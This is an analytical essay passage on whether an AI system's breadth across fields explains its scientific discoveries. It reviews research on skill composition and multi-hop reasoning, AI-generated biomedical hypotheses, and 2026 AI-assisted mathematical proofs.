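A simpler experiment is to give a model two skills or facts and check whether it can use them together. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. They then picked a few skills and a topic at random and had the model write a short text on that topic using all of those skills.

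One item required three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group). GPT-4 wrote a boast in which the duel was a "dance with steel" and victory was as certain as a falling object hitting the ground. The duellist was nimble, like most others with the same reputation, and would lose only if the ground was uneven. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when told to check its answer. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for items with four skills.

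There are 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and 7.9 billion when each set is paired with a topic, so no training text could contain more than a fraction of them. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination that was not in its training data. Most models of the time failed with three skills. In a controlled test in *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a small model with 3 billion parameters also combined skills in a new way. It learned two logical skills separately, then used both in one text without having been trained on them together.

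These tests specify which skills to combine, so they leave out the hardest part of making a discovery. They resemble the version of the tumour experiment in which the experimenter told people to use the story.

Questions that chain facts together are a slightly closer test of combining knowledge, because the model has to find the linking fact itself. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 couples. A model might learn from one text that Russ is married to Hay and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Models that could write out their reasoning usually answered correctly. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they knew both facts perfectly and had been trained on worked examples about 450 of the couples.

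One possible explanation is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. The model has to look up Russ's spouse, Hay, before it can look up Hay's birthplace. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model has already passed that layer by the time it identifies Hay. But when Balesni and colleagues trained a model to store the marriages in earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, it still failed. Models did succeed when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when one was a real fact from their original training.

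It is harder to test models fairly on real facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" so often that it gives the right answer without working out that the year was 1984. The researchers therefore dropped questions whose starting term and answer might have appeared together in training.

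Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions they got 3.9% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance with four steps. Letting Gemini 3 Pro count to 300 before answering accounted for 14 points of its 60%, so even meaningless extra text helped. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three steps perfectly.

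The ability seems to come late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. They were then given three people's birth years, followed by three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for a birth year that took two steps to find, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

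None of this stops models from solving a problem once both facts are in view, since they can now write out long chains of reasoning. It matters more for noticing that two facts are connected. A doctor who reads that a patient has thick blood may think of fish oil without trying to, but a model that mostly combines facts in writing needs some reason to write down the fact that leads to the other.

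### Does practice teach models to combine skills?

Reinforcement learning could give models the habit of combining what they know, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new or only makes a model's existing methods more reliable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using functions that change a string of letters. To illustrate, if *f* reverses a word and *g* doubles its last letter, then *g*(*f*(cat)) is "tacc". The model already knew each function and had to learn to apply one to the result of the other.

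After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the model could handle new pairs and longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task, where the model knew the basic operations but had never practised combining them. Ordinary training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at each one but still unable to combine them.

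*Select and Improve* (2026) reports less encouraging results on problems that chain together pieces of arithmetic in a finite field, with each answer feeding into the next piece. The model learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five pieces unless it had already seen some examples with two, even though it could do each piece individually.

The difference may depend on how often a model succeeds by luck, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model without practice handles each link correctly one time in ten, it completes a two-link chain once in 100 attempts but a five-link chain only once in 100,000. Whether training works would then depend on starting with easy combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the view that such training can produce new abilities. In an artificial symbol-rewriting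 task, a trained model solved problems that it had rarely solved before training, even with far more attempts.

Results in mathematics are similar. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, and models trained on these pairs got better at chains of three. *OMEGA* (2025) tested a harder task, solving problems that need two skills at once. Models that practised the skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them.

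That failure matters more for the uniform expert. In a chain, each specialist could do one link and pass on the result, so a team loses little by dividing the work. An implant whose chip, materials and biology all constrain each other is more like the *OMEGA* problems. The models in these studies were small and their skills were much simpler than real expertise, so the results don't show a limit on what the best systems can do. But they suggest that a developer could train a model to expert level in a hundred fields, one at a time, and get a model that rarely uses two of them together. Some practice on problems that cross fields might fix this, and if Yuan and colleagues' transfer result holds for real subjects, the practice wouldn't have to cover all 4,950 pairs of fields.

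### What have AI systems found in biomedicine?

FutureHouse's system Robin links a disease to an existing drug, much as Swanson linked Raynaud's to fish oil. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible mechanisms. It focused on a layer of cells behind the retina that normally clear away debris by engulfing it, and proposed looking for drugs that make them engulf more. After reading about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 drugs, and people tested the five it ranked highest.

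One of the five, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, worked. It blocks an enzyme called rho kinase. Robin recommended measuring which genes the compound switched on, and the measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin then suggested more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

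Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an increase, but the difference is large enough to justify caution about the size of any effect that only an AI system has calculated. The cells were in a dish, and nobody had yet shown that the drug helps an animal or a patient.

Much of the link was already published. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps human cells of this kind engulf debris, and researchers had proposed rho kinase blockers for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say the new part was proposing them for the dry form because of their effect on engulfing. An eye specialist could understand every step, and ripasudil is already an eye drug, so the discovery hardly combines knowledge from distant fields. The study also didn't compare Robin with human specialists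 choosing 15 drugs from the same literature, so we can't tell whether Robin's reading gave it any advantage other than speed.

Google's AI co-scientist was given a test much like the one Wolf proposed. Researchers asked it a question that had taken them years of experiments to answer, and whose answer they hadn't yet published (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). The microbiologist José Penadés and a team at Imperial College London had been studying how the same mobile pieces of DNA reach different species of bacteria. They had found that the pieces use tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter new hosts.

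According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, a research team's work took most of a decade, and Google's AI co-scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes a researcher who says the system proposed the same hypothesis as the team. The team had already confirmed that hypothesis in its own laboratory experiments.

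The comparison between a decade and two days overstates the system's advantage, because most of the decade was spent on experiments and the system did none. The researchers also gave the system a big hint, their 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. When they published it, they believed that the pieces could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the pieces could also use loose tails outside the cell. The system may have found the answer because it overlooked the restriction that had held the researchers back. If so, it had an outsider's advantage that a mind trained to think like the best microbiologist might have lacked. The system also did not come up with the question itself, which was the ability Wolf most wanted to test.

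Papers on both systems appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams expect a scientist will always be involved, and that Robin's suggested treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Google has since connected the co-scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues had the co-scientist design a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, using a partly automated reactor. The resulting material was layered and shared key structural features with MXenes.

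The premise of Patel's question is therefore out of date. Models have made new connections that held up in laboratory tests, and AI systems have since settled famous problems in mathematics. A weaker version still applies to the natural sciences. The confirmed biomedical results are modest and lie within single areas of medicine or microbiology, and a person chose the problem in each case. If having everything in one memory were enough, one would expect many more links between subjects whose specialists never meet.

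### Why do good proposals turn into poor results?

Most studies rate proposals because few ideas have been carried out and their results reported, but these ratings can be very misleading. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas about language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated the AI's proposals higher. The researchers then randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 other experts, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out an idea and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the finished work. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

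| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with 19 human and 24 AI projects, those final differences weren't statistically significant. Three of the four are significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The people who carried out the AI ideas knew their topics slightly better than those who carried out the human ideas, and spent fewer hours on the work, an average of 94 compared with 113. Reviewers judged the two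 groups equally faithful to the original ideas.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. A less noticed result about the human judges should hold up longer. Across the projects, experts' scores for a proposal mostly correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished work. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative.

The critic in Gwern's loop would do the same job as those reviewers, and the calculation above assumed that it wrongly passes only one worthless idea in 1,000. Human experts judging ideas in their own field seem far less accurate than that. Current models may have their own weaknesses as critics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which language models' reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

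A system with top human skill in every field would judge an idea that spans oncology and chip design better than an oncologist or a chip designer could, because it would understand both parts. But it would judge each part only as well as the best human expert, who often has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Google DeepMind's essay already describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

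## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about breadth?

In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model used tools from number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. Mathematicians can check a proof directly, whereas AI ideas in biomedicine are hard to judge without clinical trials. The case also comes with unusually good testimony about why people had missed the answer. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, simplifies the proof and includes comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote it.

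### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) gives two easy examples, a row of points with *n* − 1 such pairs and a square grid with about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by counting pairs of grid points a longer distance apart and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so there are 16 possible steps of length √65 from one grid point to another (eight for each sum, allowing for direction and order). In a large grid, nearly every point has 16 partners at that distance, which makes about 8*n* pairs.

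The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both of these primes split in two if one treats grid points as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Thus 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, and both have length √65. Bringing in 17, which also splits, doubles the number of directions to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow to hold them. Erdős's best grids have about

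*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent falls to zero as *n* grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

The model found arrangements whose extra term doesn't fall to zero. It fixed the primes and changed the number system, instead of using more and more primes. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the solutions of certain equations, such as *i* or √5, and all the numbers that can be made from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, so the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a single prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᶠ combinations without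 any larger primes. In the right fields, enough of these combinations produce separate steps of length 1, though not all of them do.

Each number in such a field has *f* complex coordinates. The construction takes numbers whose coordinates are all below a fixed size and plots one coordinate of each as a point on the plane. As *f* rises, the number of points and the number of possible steps both grow exponentially. As an invented example, suppose each increase of 1 in *f* multiplies the number of points, *n*, by 1,000 and the number of partners each point has by 2. Then *n* is 1,000ᶠ and each point has 2ᶠ partners, or about *n*^0.1. The number of pairs therefore grows like *n*^1.1 however large *n* gets.

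The true gain is far smaller. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues guarantees an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, and Will Sawin, one of its nine co-authors, raised it to 1.014. Any fixed exponent above 1 refutes Erdős's conjecture.

This requires fields whose degree rises without limit while their numbers stay densely packed. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build infinite "towers" of such fields. Number theorists knew the towers well and had used them to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, so the towers already had some use in geometry. Even so, according to OpenAI, their connection to distances in the plane came as a great surprise.

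### Four unlikely conditions

Sawin explains why people who tried other number fields would probably have given up, though the idea may look obvious because Erdős's grid already uses a number field. The natural approach is to pick one field and let the size of the region grow. This gives Erdős's old result again for every field, so nothing suggests that a field of higher degree would help. The improvement appears only if one fixes the region's size and lets the field's degree grow.

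Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, lists four things a good mathematician would have had to do or know to find the counterexample. The table adds an invented figure for the share of mathematicians who meet each condition.

| Condition | Share who meet it |
| --- | --- |
| Spends significant time on the problem | 1 in 50 |
| Seriously tries to disprove the conjecture | 1 in 10 |
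| Thinks other number fields are worth a long exploration | 1 in 10 |
| Knows enough about towers of fields to finish the argument | 1 in 50 |

If the conditions are independent, one mathematician in 250,000 meets all four. Teaching every mathematician the number theory would raise that to one in 5,000, as would persuading them all to work on the problem. Doing both would raise it to one in 100, because the two 50-fold gains multiply to a 2,500-fold gain. This is Kremer's multiplying rule applied to the chance of finding a proof. Breadth makes the other three conditions far more valuable, but if every mathematician gained only breadth, 4,999 out of 5,000 would still lack at least one of the other three.

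The conditions probably aren't independent, which makes breadth more valuable. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. But Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who work in number theory, had never heard of it, and Daniel Litt, who knew the towers well enough that OpenAI asked him to help check the proof, had only seen it on Bloom's website. If only one in 500 of the people who know the number theory works seriously on the problem, the chance of meeting all four conditions drops to one in 2.5 million, and teaching everyone the number theory raises it 500-fold rather than 50-fold.

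The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, is good evidence that people lacked more than knowledge. Tsimerman had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture using number fields of limited degree. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. It involves many choices, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and it's hard to keep an intuition for how they interact. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an edge because they can stay with such a calculation for longer without getting overwhelmed.

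Bloom credits the model with both patience and a familiarity with "a vast array of technical machinery". Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. This tests only the effect of patience, so separating the two contributions would also require varying how much number theory the model knows.

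The knowledge required was also fairly modest. Victor Wang says that the full argument takes only a few pages for readers with one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. The model's own version was more complicated than necessary, and Sawin later saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many. So a system well below the uniform expert could have made the discovery, which required combining two fields but not the world's best knowledge of either.

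### Would a team have found it?

Wood believes that if someone had asked a group with the same expertise as these nine to find a counterexample a month earlier, the group would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, and the experts might not have agreed to work on the problem.

If Wood is right, the result doesn't pass the second bar, since that bar assumes a team that has already come together. The model still did better than the actual mathematical profession, where people who knew the problem seldom met people who knew the towers. But Wood is judging in hindsight, and the imagined team is told to look for a counterexample. That is valuable help, because most people who had worked on the problem had been trying to prove the conjecture.

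Now and then a famous problem turns out to have a short, clever solution, as with the sensitivity conjecture in computer science. Litt suggests that experts may overlook such solutions because they have settled on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from an area that most of them don't know. If so, Litt argues, the incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science".

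Breadth would help only with the unfamiliar ideas, because an expert in every field could still share the common belief that Erdős was right. Litt also thinks that such problems have been rare. In arithmetic geometry, Litt's own area, famous problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument, and there are too few researchers to give any problem enough attention. A system with broad expertise could help with that shortage, but so could more specialists.

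### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. One looks for the shortest series of hints that would let suitable experts reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), the experts could also do without them by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like

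2ᵏ + *t*

where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hints in hand.

For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin like this:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Try number fields of increasing degree, with primes of limited size.

Choosing between a proof and a counterexample takes one bit, but that bit was more useful than usual because the answer was so unexpected. Gowers had thought a little about the problem without considering that the conjecture might be false. Generalising the best known construction is such common advice that a good code would use few bits for it. Sawin suggested the hint about increasing degree, and thought an expert might need more help after it. Even so, Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints is fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, about the number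 of different distances among *n* points, probably needs a much longer series, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

Patience can make up for a short missing hint but not for a long one, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities to test. If testing each possible series of hints takes an hour, finding a missing hint of 10 bits could take 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Finding one of 20 bits could take over 500 years, and one of 30 bits over 500,000 years.

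Gowers concludes that AI may have a distinct advantage on certain kinds of problem, as long as the proof doesn't need too long a hint. Its encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics lets it find surprising connections, and it can pursue unlikely ones that people might skip for fear of wasting time.

By this measure, a specialist in discrete geometry who doesn't know the towers needs a longer hint than someone who does, and every 10 bits that breadth saves make the search about 1,000 times shorter. But a system with broad knowledge also has more fields to choose from. Picking one field out of 100 takes nearly 7 bits, so trying them all in turn makes the search 100 times longer. Breadth therefore helps most when a specialist would have to reinvent a whole theory, and much less when the specialist could have worked out the missing idea in an afternoon.

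Gowers didn't expect the limit to short hints to last. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could more easily imagine a system finding a counterexample by luck. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the advantage Gowers had noticed was not limited to counterexamples.

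A single model working across nearly all of mathematics has impressive coverage, but that doesn't show that combining fields made it more capable. A number theorist could have tackled the number theory problems and a geometer the geometry problems, without either needing the other's subject. We can't tell whether the results depend on combining fields without knowing how the model found them, and OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

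The number of problems tried matters, because a list of 4,000 is bound to include some that are easier than anyone realised. Litt had observed in May that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through long lists of problems and solving some of them.

The model didn't spend a huge effort on each problem. According to Leech and colleagues, an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. The uniform expert thinks at human speed. If that means about 200 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of speech, one result would take it between 83 and 1,667 hours. Going through all 4,000 problems at the same effort would take between 38 and 760 years of continuous thought. The expert would produce between ten results a year and one every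 two years, in any area of mathematics. That output would be remarkable for one mathematician, but a good department might match it.

The most important result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some that mathematicians understand completely, its zeros (the inputs where the function equals zero) all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeros in this strip all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

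As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give a bound of about 10⁸.

The paper's stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. This is recombination, but specialists in the area may have already known both methods, so knowledge from distant fields may have contributed little. The result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Without a fuller account of the search, we can't tell whether the model succeeded by working out why the methods should fit together or by trying a great many ways of joining them.

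A related result in the same release is stronger evidence against the breadth explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the model proved that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist. These zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function would have a real part very close to 1 and would disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within weeks, mathematicians working with AI were publishing increasingly simple versions of the proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages while trying to use only elementary, classical methods.

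If three pages of classical methods are enough, the specialists who failed for decades already had the tools they needed in their own field and didn't find the right way to use them. A broad search may still have helped, because people often discover a proof using advanced methods and later find that it doesn't need them. But the simplified unit distance proof still needs number theory that most geometers don't know, whereas Barreto's proof seems to need nothing comparable.

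Another of the October papers does seem to depend on several fields. It concerns whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to define the whole numbers among the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody managed to do so. The model avoided that step by using two other new results from the same release, one of them about elliptic curves. It therefore had to advance number theory to settle a question about computation. But logicians and number theorists had long worked together on such questions, so it is less clear than in the unit distance case that people with the necessary expertise had never met.

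### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test of the breadth explanation than Erdős's problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that one could reasonably have suspected AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since people had for decades named an AI proof of it as the obvious warning sign of very advanced AI.

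*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes the proof in three stages. The proof starts with a limit on how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values. It then uses classical analysis to show that a zero to the right of the centre line would break this limit. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the left.

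Almost all the difficulty lies in establishing the limit, which draws on several branches of modern number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years (reported in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few people could know all of that well, so breadth must have helped, though it is breadth within one part of mathematics. The unit distance proof is far simpler, but it joins subjects whose researchers had less contact with each other.

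Human guidance played a larger part than in May or October. Torres reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler version of the problem and guided Claude to a similar situation in the actual problem, after which Claude took the lead.

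Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Stepanov's older proof of the simpler version relies on making a function vanish many times at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate each repetition with a "theta lift", an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

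Alpöge had little mastery of the advanced theory that this part of the proof required, so Claude supplied that expertise. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge gave hints to a system with knowledge of the literature, and those hints may have removed most of the search. But Claude's proposal of a chain of √*X* lifts looks more like an idea that someone else would have needed a hint to find than the result of following one.

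The timing also suggests that breadth isn't the whole explanation. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, starts with a method that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the finished result 41 days later, on 16 November. Number theorists had known most of the other ingredients for years. The change seems to have been that there was a new idea, and a system was available to spend weeks working out its consequences.

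Nobody has tried to reproduce the proof using Claude without Alpöge, or using Alpöge and a team of human specialists in place of Claude, so there is no direct way to separate their contributions. It is also too early to say whether the proof needs fifty years of number theory or whether much of that can be removed, as it was from the Landau-Siegel proof. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, still a draft at 265 pages, reduces the central limit to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove.

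### Does this carry over to other work?

OpenAI argues that the abilities used in the unit distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant areas, will also help in biology, engineering and medicine. That seems likely, but mathematics differs from those subjects in ways that make breadth unusually useful.

One difference is the cost of a failed attempt. Leech and colleagues put the computing for an average October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. At the $1 million per test assumed earlier for untried ideas, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 billion. If 9% of the ideas worked, which would be an excellent rate in medicine, each success would cost about $11 million. In mathematics, a system can pursue thousands of unlikely connections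 and let a proof checker or a few experts discard the failures.

Mathematicians can also use results from other fields more safely than experimental scientists can. A theorem about number fields is still true when a geometer uses it, so a proof can combine a hundred theorems without becoming less certain. Experimental findings often depend on the conditions of the experiment. If each finding independently has a 90% chance of holding in a new setting, an argument that needs ten of them has only about a 35% chance of being right.

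The areas closest to mathematics are those with equally definite tests. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) suggests proving that critical software is free of bugs. Parts of chip design are similar because a computer can check whether a circuit meets its specification, whereas an oncologist can't check a treatment that way.

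Discrete geometry and algebraic number theory are separate fields that each take years of training, but they share a language and a standard of proof, and a mathematician in one can learn enough of the other in a year or so. None of the 2026 proofs joined subjects as different as oncology and chip design. People had also already stated each problem precisely and recognised it as important. A hospital that wants to reduce deaths from sepsis doesn't start with a precisely stated problem, and much of the work is deciding whether the answer lies in biology, software or staff rotas.

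## How much of the advantage would come from breadth, and how much from speed, copying and memory?

The AI systems behind the proofs of 2026 had broader mathematical knowledge than any one person, but they also had other advantages. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Claude kept working on one method for weeks. To judge how much breadth contributes, we have to separate it from what a system gains just by being software.

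Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. The uniform expert thinks at human speed and exists as a single copy, so it has few of them.

| Advantage | What it allows | Does the uniform expert have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | No |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | No |
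| Memory | Memorising much of the internet and keeping far more in mind at once | Long-term memory only |
| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, perhaps while running | Yes, but it adds no skill |
| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing and restoring a mind with all it has learned | Backups only |
| Shared experience | Learning directly from what other copies have done | No |

Breadth isn't on the list. Memory comes closest, since nobody could master a hundred fields with a human capacity for learning and remembering. But a large store of knowledge is different from a large working memory, and people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. A uniform expert with the same limit would know every constraint on a medical implant's chip, materials and biology, but would have to consider them a few at a time and rely on notes for the rest. So when people imagine one mind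 seeing how everything fits together, they may be crediting breadth with something that also takes a superhuman working memory.

A huge memory might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that exchanges information quickly may not need such models and may never form them. That would make recombination harder, because linking two fields often means seeing that both contain the same abstract pattern, like the army and the rays in the tumour experiment. However, AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree.

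One of the uniform expert's worst problems is that it has only about 88 hours a year to keep up with each of a hundred fields. Fast reading would help. At the reading speed of current models, it could read a field's new papers in about an hour, though it would still have to think about what they imply.

### Adding speed and copies

This example uses invented numbers to compare a uniform expert with two groups of human experts. The uniform expert works around the clock for a year in each of three cases, which are one copy at human speed, one copy at ten times that speed, and 1,000 copies at the faster speed. The first human group is a team of 200 top experts who each work 2,000 hours in that year. The second is 10,000 experts who work for ten years, the smallest group that fits Genewein and colleagues' test for ASI.

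The result depends on how well the work divides. If it divides perfectly, everyone's hours add up. For programmers, the AI Futures Project uses roughly a square-root rule, in which a hundred times as many people get as much done as the original group working ten times faster. The table applies both rules to both sides and shows how many expert hours each of the system's hours must be worth for the two sides to tie.

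| The system | 200 experts, hours add up | 200 experts, square-root rule | 10,000 experts, hours add up | 10,000 experts, square-root rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy at human speed | 46 | 3.2 | 23,000 | 228 |
| One copy, ten times faster | 4.6 | 0.32 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1,000 copies, ten times faster | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.72 |

Where the figure is below 1, the system wins even if breadth makes its hours no more valuable than anyone else's.

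With breadth alone, the system has to get at least 3.2 times as much out of each hour as the 200 experts do. That is possible on work where the experts keep misunderstanding each other, but the best measured lead for a single AI agent over a well-chosen team was only 1.6-fold, on the *Minecraft* tasks. The system does much better against a small team. Under the square-root rule, it outperforms five experts about twofold even without any benefit from breadth, because it works around the clock. So breadth could take it past the second bar on tightly connected work that needs a few people, but probably not on large projects.

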